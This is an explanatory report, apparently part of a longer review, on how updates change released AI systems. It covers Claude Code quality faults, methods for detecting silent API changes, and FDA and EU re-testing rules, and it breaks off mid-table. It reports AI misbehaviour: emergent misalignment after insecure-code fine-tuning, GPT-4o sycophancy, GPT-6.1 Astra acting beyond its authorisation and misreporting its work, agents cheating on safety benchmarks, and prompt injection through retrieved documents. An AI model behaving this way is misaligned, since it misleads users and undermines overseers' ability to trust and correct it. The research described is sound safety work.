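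Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the paper's first version in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the paper did not show a loss of capability. They found that in the March responses, the model usually listed a number's possible divisors without dividing by any of them. On this view, both versions were guessing, and the only change was in which answer they usually guessed.

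Another task in the revised paper shows the change more clearly. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits leads to 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in a short range, with or without an instruction to reason step by step.

| GPT-4 version | Direct answer | With the instruction to reason |
|---|---|---|
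| March 2023 | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June 2023 | 32.0% | 35.2% |

Reasoning tripled the March version's accuracy, so the steps did contribute to its answers on this task. The June version mostly ignored the instruction to reason, and its replies averaged 10 characters, down from over 2,000 for the March version. Without reasoning, the June version did slightly better than the March version. These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim that the update changed behaviour, but they don't rule out that the June version had also become worse at reasoning.

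The older GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction on the same task, rising from 30.6% to 48.2%. Whether "ChatGPT" seemed to have improved could therefore depend on which model someone used and what they asked it.

#### Claude Code in spring 2026

Sceptics in 2023 explained the complaints differently, saying that people notice more of a chatbot's limits as they use it more. In 2026 users of Claude Code complained for about six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), and this time there were real faults. Willison (2026), an independent developer, pointed out that the faults were in the harness, not in the models.

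Anthropic traced the complaints to the three product changes described at the start, which affected reasoning effort, stored reasoning and answer length. None of them changed a model's weights.

| Change | In effect | Models affected | Why testing did not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Tests showed slightly lower intelligence, and Anthropic accepted this in return for much shorter waits |
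| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it |
| Limits on answer length | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Weeks of tests on a narrower set of evaluations showed no loss |

The dates help explain why the complaints were confusing. Two of the changes were active together from March 26 to April 7, and none was active between April 10 and April 16. Each change affected different users, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first found the reports hard to separate from ordinary variation in feedback, as it had with complaints about its server faults the year before.

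Anthropic explained the lower reasoning effort in a message inside the product and later made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default. A change can therefore lower the quality most people get even when it is disclosed.

The deletion bug was much harder to find. It went undetected through human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Experiments also hid it, including a change in how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. After the investigation began, Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause. The bug also stopped the system from reusing stored input, which the company thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

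Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised to gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence, after a longer trial period, and to have more of its staff use the same version as customers. These measures address the faults it found. But the account is the company's own, and it includes a measured loss only for the length limits.

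### Detecting a change from outside

A version name may not always refer to the same fixed model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their models through an API, which lets other programs use the models. All nine offered names with a date or other version label, but only five documented a name that stays with one fixed version. Two published a list of which version each general name currently points to. The general name "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024, but the model behind it has changed several times.

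None of the nine companies published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request was the one the company had evaluated for safety. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update broadly, so an undisclosed change to a safety filter counts even if the weights stay the same. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence for the scores.

#### Repeating the same questions

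The simplest check is to send a service the same questions every day. A project called DailyBench did this four times a day for five models but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Ordinary benchmarks also miss small changes, because a model's probabilities can shift without changing many of its answers.

Another approach compares the text itself. *You've Changed* (2025) collects responses to the same prompts at different times and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose a tester measured response length, and 40% of the older responses but 65% of the newer ones had fewer than 100 words. If that gap of 25 percentage points were the largest, the test would calculate how often chance would produce a gap at least that large. The method could also detect hidden instructions added to a prompt and changes in the mix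 of models behind a service.

#### Tracking token probabilities

Some services report the log probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these to detect changes by sending the letter "x" and requesting one token in return.

The reported values vary a little between identical requests, so the method takes ten responses from each date. It averages the value for each token and then averages the differences between the dates:

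S = average over tokens of |earlier mean − later mean|

A program then shuffles the 20 responses into two random groups many times, recalculating S each time. If 1% of the shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01.

The researchers tested this on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The table shows each method's AUC, the probability that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. The costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The last row shows a newer method that was tested separately on nine models, so it is only roughly comparable.

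| Method | What the tester collects | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Text comparison | Responses to 25 prompts, 50 tokens each | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | The start of replies to five short prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Token probabilities and the benchmark are equally accurate to within the margin of error, but one costs over 2,000 times as much as the other. Token probabilities also revealed some much smaller changes, including a single step of fine-tuning.

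The main drawback is that few services report these values. Only 23% of those the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

#### Inputs on the border

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes the need for reported probabilities when checking whether a model has changed. The method searches for border inputs, which are prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, a model normally returns the same first token every time, but on a border input, rounding differences make it switch between the two. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which the model returns only one of them.

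Suppose both tokens are equally likely before an update. Three responses to one border input will all be the same a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. The chance that this happens on five separate inputs is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%, so identical responses on all five are strong evidence of a change.

The search found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial services. At $2.20 a year, the price in the table, the best competing text-only method had an AUC of 0.61. It reached 0.88 only at $67 a year.

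#### What monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues used token probabilities to check 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved models with openly published weights, which users might expect to stay fixed. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services.

Most of the 37 suspected changes remain unconfirmed. The researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. They also asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly, and two did not reply.

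The border-input study followed 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Public records confirm one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

#### False alarms and blind spots

These methods don't show whether a detected change came from new weights, new server software or different chips, or whether it made the service better or worse. A test of the first token can miss an update that only shortens answers, and a provider could recognise the monitoring requests and keep its responses to them unchanged. Limits on requests can also block a test. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token checks there.

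*AgentProv* (2026) finds that testers who compare providers by their models' text can wrongly conclude that a provider has swapped models when it has only added its own system prompt. It instead compares which tools a model chooses in given situations, because small changes to the prompt rarely affect that choice. This method suits services that let the model use tools, but users may still care about a new system prompt, since one of the Claude Code faults was a system prompt change.

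Finding out what a change did requires a full test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a fairness audit that tested whether models from five providers favoured some company founders over others. The researchers ran it in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using 248,400 requests in total. An auditor could make small daily checks and repeat an audit of this size only after detecting a change. But checks through an API would have missed all three Claude Code faults, because the faults affected the product, not the API.

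## Safety risks when abilities change after release

A developer's safety tests measure a system as it was when tested, and a later update can make it more capable of harm or weaken its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a well-documented failure in a released product. Much of the other evidence comes from experiments, which can isolate a cause but often use smaller models or more extreme training data than a company would.

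### When a safety test expires

Before release, developers test whether a model can help with serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network, and choose safeguards to match. The results depend on the harness and inference budget they use. In AISI's hacking tests, for example, the best models could complete much longer tasks when they had more tokens. A developer who tested only with a small budget could choose safeguards that are too weak for the same model running with a larger one.

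A company that runs its own model can withdraw a harness or cap the budget. It loses that control if it publishes the weights or someone steals them, because anyone who has them can add tools that did not exist when the model was tested.

For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", in which developers restrict a model once they project that later improvements will make it dangerous, without waiting for a test to show the danger. The size of the buffer depends on how quickly such improvements arrive. Lifland, Becker and Campos made a rough forecast of these improvements in March 2024, as part of risk assessment work at SaferAI, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*.

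They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, in multiples of training computation. For an average task, they put the gains available by October 2023 at 169 for better fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying these together would give a factor of about 860 million, which is far too high because many enhancements do the same job. Lifland and colleagues therefore gave less weight to each smaller gain:

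total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

Here C₀ is the largest of the five gains and C₄ is the smallest. With M = 0.6, the total is about 45,000. The trend line through the totals for earlier dates rises about tenfold a year.

The value of M is a guess, and it greatly affects the forecast. The last column of the table applies each rate to a hypothetical model that would need 30 times as much training computation to become dangerous.

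| M | Growth in total gain per year | Time until later enhancements use up a 30-fold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 30 months |
| 0.45 | 6 times | 22 months |
| 0.6 | 10 times | 18 months |
| 0.8 | 40 times | 11 months |

Lifland and colleagues caution against taking the tenfold figure too seriously, because many of the estimates of gains behind it are educated guesses and part of the trend comes from spending more computation on each answer. The growth must also slow for any one model. They doubt, for example, that any enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They recommend experiments that keep the model fixed, combine enhancements and measure performance on dangerous tasks directly.

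A safety tester can also get some idea of what a model might do with a future harness by running each task many times. In Kim and colleagues' LawBench experiment, the model had sometimes succeeded with the old harness at most of the tasks that a better harness let it do reliably. This check works less well when a later harness gives the model new information or tools.

### Retraining that weakens safeguards

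Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and to be honest, so these safeguards depend on the same weights as the models' other skills. Further training can weaken the safeguards even if nobody intends it to.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. It also gave harmful or hostile answers, some saying that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same kind of training. The team first reported this effect in February 2025 and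 called it emergent misalignment.

The misalignment disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class about security, so insecure code alone did not cause it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. In the original examples, the assistant gave users insecure code without telling them it was insecure. The misaligned models still usually refused openly harmful requests, so a safety test that counted only refusals could have missed the problem.

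Models also gave misaligned answers more often when asked to format their answers as Python code, even if they had seemed unaffected when asked plain questions. A developer who fine-tunes a coding assistant therefore has to test its safety on coding work as well as in ordinary conversation.

#### How often it happens

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They ran the insecure-code training twice on each of 12 open models and tested the resulting models on 240 unfinished sentences. To separate emergent misalignment from the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code.

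Two of the 12 models became more misaligned than their copies in both runs, three did so in one run, and seven did so in neither. Those two were the only open models of the 12 that had more than 200 billion parameters and that developers had already trained as assistants. The effect was also generally stronger in larger models, which is a reason for caution about commercial systems.

Training data can matter as much as the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. However, the data in such experiments is usually much worse than what a careful company would use. Betley and colleagues cite a study that mixed secure and insecure code and found misalignment only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure.

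*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold can substantially change the measured rate of misalignment. The usual tests may also count a general loss of capability as misalignment. Researchers still disagree about the cause of misalignment, with some attributing it to a harmful persona already present in the model and others to the training process.

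#### Can developers prevent it?

Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after 8 of 40 training steps, with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the new skill. They could not save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of its misalignment and kept almost all of the skill. This fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that gentler fine-tuning causes less forgetting.

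Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a simple solution. In their runs with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, skill at the task kept improving after misalignment began to appear, so stopping early would have lost some of that skill. The two studies used different models and measures, and Schreiber and Goldstein counted a version as safe if they detected no significant difference, so they could have missed a small one. Early stopping also requires the developer to test for misalignment during training, or at least to stop once the new skill levels off.

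Repairing the model afterwards can fix only part of the problem. In the financial-advice experiment, the researchers adjusted the model's internal activations towards honesty. Its score on an honesty benchmark rose from 46.2% to 79.4%, above the original model's 56.3%, but 24.2% of its open-ended answers were still misaligned. A developer who measured only honesty would have missed this remaining misalignment.

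*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that three remedies developers use all reduced misalignment, but some of it remained and appeared only in certain contexts, including after harmless prompts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good examples differed in length from the bad ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, further training could make the models misaligned again.

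### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This behaviour could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Rewarding users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

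OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic evaluations | Generally good | None of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small group of users | Users seemed to like the new version | The metrics measured approval, which flattery can increase |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results |
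| Safety evaluations | OpenAI does not report a failure | The tests that could block a release focused on malicious users |

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

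This case shows that an ordinary product update can weaken a safeguard in real use. But OpenAI did not publish sycophancy rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how large the change was. The company's explanation of the cause is an early assessment, not the result of an experiment that removed one change at a time.

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests found a different regression before release. According to a company statement in Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorisation or accurately report what it had done. Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026) relays a report that the model had improved by being less lazy. A model that works harder to finish a task may also be more likely to continue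 without permission, but OpenAI has not said that one change caused the other.

### Documents and notes from outside the developer's control

A system can also become less safe without any change to its weights if someone else changes what it reads. The harness puts the developer's rules, the user's request and any retrieved text into one input. If a web page or file contains an instruction, the model may follow it as if it came from the user, which researchers call prompt injection.

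Documents can cause harm without containing instructions. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiment, models answered far fewer questions correctly when they searched a collection stripped of good evidence than when they had no search tool. The result shows how much bad material can mislead a model, but not how often a planted document would succeed in a normal collection.

Retrieved text may also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. Refusal tests typically send the request by itself, but a deployed system may place several pages of documents beside it. Betley and colleagues' results with Python formatting show that the surrounding text can change how often a fine-tuned model misbehaves. A developer who adds a search tool should therefore repeat the refusal tests with the tool turned on.

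Even a small share of bad documents can reach many users. If 1% of the passages in a collection are corrupted and a system retrieves ten at random for each request, the chance of retrieving at least one bad passage is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Real retrieval isn't random, so the risk is higher for questions that closely match the bad passages and lower for others. Retrieving a bad passage also doesn't mean the model will follow it.

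A system's own notes can make it less cautious without outside interference. In the memory experiment by Chen, Huang and colleagues, an agent learned to ask for missing details, but did so much less often after later tasks taught it to act without asking. The test measured helpfulness, not safety, but the same kind of change would be dangerous in an agent that is supposed to ask before deleting files or spending money.

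The evidence from real use is weaker. During its GPT-4o investigation, OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. One possible explanation is that the model remembers a user's opinion and agrees with it in later conversations, but OpenAI did not test this.

Once someone finds a bad document or note, deleting it is much easier than retraining a model. The damage is harder to undo if a developer has already trained a model on it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a model on number sequences written by a misaligned one. They had removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the training could still cause misalignment. Filtering out visibly harmful content may therefore not be enough when one model is trained on another's output.

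### One update for every user

A mistake in an update to a popular product's default model can affect all of the product's users at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the April 2025 update, which took about two days to roll out.

When a system has hundreds of millions of users, even very rare failures affect many people. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. Among 500 million users, that is 5,000 people a week. A one-week trial with 10,000 users would have about a 90% chance of including no such case. The trial would need roughly 300,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and someone would still have to recognise it.

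Using the same model everywhere also makes second opinions less useful. If two unrelated systems are each wrong 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only 0.25% of the time. Two products that use the same model may make the same mistake in up to 5% of cases. In practice, different models also share some mistakes, so the benefit of using two is smaller than this example suggests.

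Companies can limit how many people an update reaches by releasing it to different groups at different times. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an August update that gave free users a new default model and paying users a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while its coding product, Codex, kept the July version. This reduced the number of people exposed to any one change. But two versions were then called GPT-5.6 Sol, so a safety result under that name also needed the month to show which version was tested.

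Central control also makes repairs faster. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a corrected version, but it cannot make people stop using the old one.

### Updates as repairs

Avoiding updates also creates safety risks. A frozen system keeps its known weaknesses, and its information goes out of date. For example, when Lewis and colleagues' system used a two-year-old index, it rarely named the current political leaders. If OpenAI had frozen GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, users would have kept the flattering version.

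An update can also fix a dangerous behaviour for all users at once. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 3, 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, meant to improve its responses to people in distress. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reports that, by its own measurement and standard, the update reduced inadequate responses by 65% to 80%. For every 100 inadequate responses before the update, 20 to 35 would remain.

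An update that improves one behaviour can make another worse. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model from August. Its health scores also fell.

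| Test | October 7 version | October 29 version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The standard error for the new version on MentalHealthBench was about 0.97 points. If the old version's was similar, the 3.05-point drop is just over two standard errors of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Infobae notes that OpenAI published no comparative results for flattery, so outsiders cannot judge whether the improvement was worth the losses.

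#### Automating the repairs

AI agents may be able to find such repairs faster than people. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and prompt injection. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each trial used about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

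The agents tried to improve three to five safety benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the new model closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gaps closed. A method that closed 40%, 40% and 5% of the gaps would have an ordinary average of about 28% but a geometric mean of 20%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero, however well it did on the others. This matters because improvements from training on only one benchmark did not carry over to other tests.

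For all ten problems, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, the repairs were partial. In two runs on sycophancy with the complete set-up, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

The study rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, school mathematics or the ability to follow instructions. It did not test other capabilities or check whether the repairs would last through extensive later training. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts from the results. In some of them, agents resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

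In a further test closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the repaired model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose the training data, so the 65% may overstate how safe the model would be in other situations.

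*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research can contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems detect, which would lead developers to release a model with false confidence in its safety. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing problems with existing benchmarks and keeping one benchmark hidden from the agents. Their method cannot fix a problem that nobody has learned to measure, and OpenAI's release tests still did not cover sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update.

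## Rules for re-testing updated systems

A safety test can stop being valid when a system changes, but repeating every test after every update would make even small improvements slow and expensive. Regulators can instead set a threshold and require a new assessment only for changes that cross it. They can also let developers describe planned changes in advance, so that regulators or assessors can consider them once, before the product goes on sale. The US rules for medical devices and the EU rules for high-risk AI systems do both. They apply a threshold to unplanned changes, and planned changes can be exempt.

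### Plans that the FDA approves in advance

Many medical devices need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before companies can sell them. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For a device that uses AI, this could mean a new application each time the manufacturer retrains the model.

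Since December 2022, US law has offered an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA reviews them together. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain.

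| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the tests limit those risks |

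The FDA recommends that a plan include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer might retrain the model on new data of the same type to make it more accurate. It might also support another make of scanner, a newer operating system or different cloud servers, or adapt the device for a particular group of patients within the population it already serves. A plan can cover hardware and software as well as the model's weights, but every change must keep the device within its intended use.

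The plan should also state how often updates will happen, whether they will be automatic, and whether all devices will receive the same version. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests clear limits on what they can change.

The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a public briefing, gives the hypothetical example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines a patient. The system's plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to find lesions faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of real lesions it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it leaves unmarked) stay above set levels.

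The manufacturer retrains the model as planned. The new version processes images 20% faster, and its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original's, so the manufacturer doesn't need to submit a new application. The manufacturer then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug. This change is not in the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

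### How a manufacturer tests a planned update

The protocol has to set the performance measures, statistical tests and pass marks before the manufacturer makes the change. The test data must be separate from the data used to train and tune the model, and should generally come from several other sites.

The pass mark also has to account for chance. Suppose a plan requires at least 90% sensitivity, and an updated device finds 184 of 200 lesions, or 92%. The standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, and a one-sided 95% lower limit is

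92 − 1.645 × 1.9 ≈ 88.9%

so the test does not rule out a sensitivity below 90%. If the device found 920 of 1,000 lesions, the lower limit would be about 90.6%, and it would pass.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original can reveal small losses that build up over time. If five updates each lower sensitivity by one point, each comparison with the previous version will show a loss of only one point, but comparing the fifth update with the original will show a loss of five.

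The manufacturer also has to test parts of the device's performance that the update was not meant to change but might have affected. This is similar to checking for leakage, although the FDA does not require Usama and Qadir's measure.

Even if an update is in the plan, the FDA treats it as a deviation if the retrained model misses a pass mark or the manufacturer does not follow the protocol. Releasing a significant change despite a deviation would probably require a new application, and the FDA can seek to seize the device or obtain a court order against the company. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application too.

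The FDA also recommends that the device's labelling mention the plan and, as updates are made, describe the changes, the data behind them and the device's current performance. If companies follow this advice, doctors will have much more information about an update than most users of commercial chatbots get.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. These include AI for certain purposes in hiring, education and law enforcement, and some AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The provider, meaning the company responsible for the system, must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets requirements in areas such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

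CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, explains when a later change requires another assessment. A "substantial modification" has to meet this condition:

unplanned change AND (effect on compliance OR new intended purpose)

A change is unplanned if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment. If such a change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or gives the system a different intended purpose, the law treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment. Under EU guidance on product safety, companies need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification did not affect.

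The Act also has an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider specified it in the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. A hiring system could keep learning from new applications without a new assessment, as long as the changes stayed within the limits the provider had assessed.

Like an FDA plan, this exception lets a provider do more of the work at the start. CERRE notes that the provider can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad assessment may take more effort, but fewer later changes could then trigger another one.

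#### Hard cases

CERRE illustrates the threshold with a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge employees for promotion, gives it performance and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos. These changes are likely to count as a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover them, but smaller changes are harder to classify.

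| Change to the hiring system | Why it is hard to classify |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for every type of job | The data and functions stay the same, but the system affects more people |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | The data are of the same kind, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change |
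| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Accuracy changes significantly, but the first assessment may have anticipated this |

A re-testing rule that applied only to changes in a model's weights would miss important changes. In the third case, the "scoring weights" are settings for how much each qualification counts. A customer can change them through the vendor's ordinary menu and reject different people as a result.

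A customer or other company that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. However, the Act does not appear to require the new provider to notify the original one directly.

Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, CERRE said these were still forthcoming. It suggested that they include numerical performance thresholds where possible, and lists of changes that do and do not qualify. EU authorities already provide such lists for medical software.

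#### One planned update, several affected systems

An update that follows a plan declared in advance can still make another system less safe. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates a patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds afterwards. The provider updates the first system on newer patient data under such a plan, and its estimates for elderly patients become more accurate.

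The alarm system was tested with the old risk estimates. Suppose it treats patients as high-risk if their estimate is above 10%, and the update lowers one patient's estimate from 12% to 8%. That patient will now get looser alarm thresholds, although nobody has changed the alarm system. If the designers chose the 10% limit to suit the old estimates, the alarm may come too late.

The first update would probably not be a substantial modification if judged on its own, and the second system has not been updated. A rule that applies to each product separately can therefore miss the change in risk. The hospital would need to test the systems together, but it is unclear under the Act which company would be responsible for a problem caused by their interaction.

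### General-purpose models

These rules are harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant because it usually has no conformity assessment for a particular use, and so no assessed version to compare with an update. The high-risk rules apply to such systems mainly when someone changes their intended purpose.

For example, a company that builds an applicant-ranking tool on top of a general assistant becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it leaves the model unchanged. It is less clear whether an employer becomes a provider when its human resources staff use the ordinary assistant to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves. If it does, many companies could take on a provider's duties without intending to.

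A company that modifies a general-purpose model, for instance by fine-tuning it, can also take on duties. According to CERRE, the company may become the provider of the modified model under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Purely internal use is generally exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, affects people's rights or is essential to a service for others.

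The Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. High-risk systems can be tested in those conditions under separate rules that require a testing plan, official oversight and informed consent. CERRE finds no equivalent rules for general-purpose models. An A/B test of an update on live users could therefore count either as research on the new version or as its release.

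### When the EU duties begin

As of December 2026, none of the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems applies. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates for these duties.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties begin |
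|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as certain hiring tools | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products covered by listed EU safety laws | August 2, 2028 |

An update can also bring an older system under the rules. According to Modulos, which sells AI governance software, high-risk systems already on the market before these dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

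This exemption could encourage companies to make large changes before the deadline and avoid them afterwards. A hiring system that went on sale in 2026 could stay exempt for years if its provider made only minor changes, while a competing system released in 2028 would have to comply from the start. The older system might also keep faults that a larger update could have fixed.

### Adding web search and a larger inference budget

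Suppose a company adds web search to a released language model and lets it use ten times as many tokens per task, without changing the weights. Both changes can make the system much more capable. The table shows how the FDA and EU high-risk rules would probably apply to three products built on the model, assuming the EU duties have taken effect.

| Product | Web search | Larger inference budget |
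|---|---|---|
| US medical device | New application if search is outside the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The same test applies, but no new application if an authorised plan covers the change and the device passes its tests |
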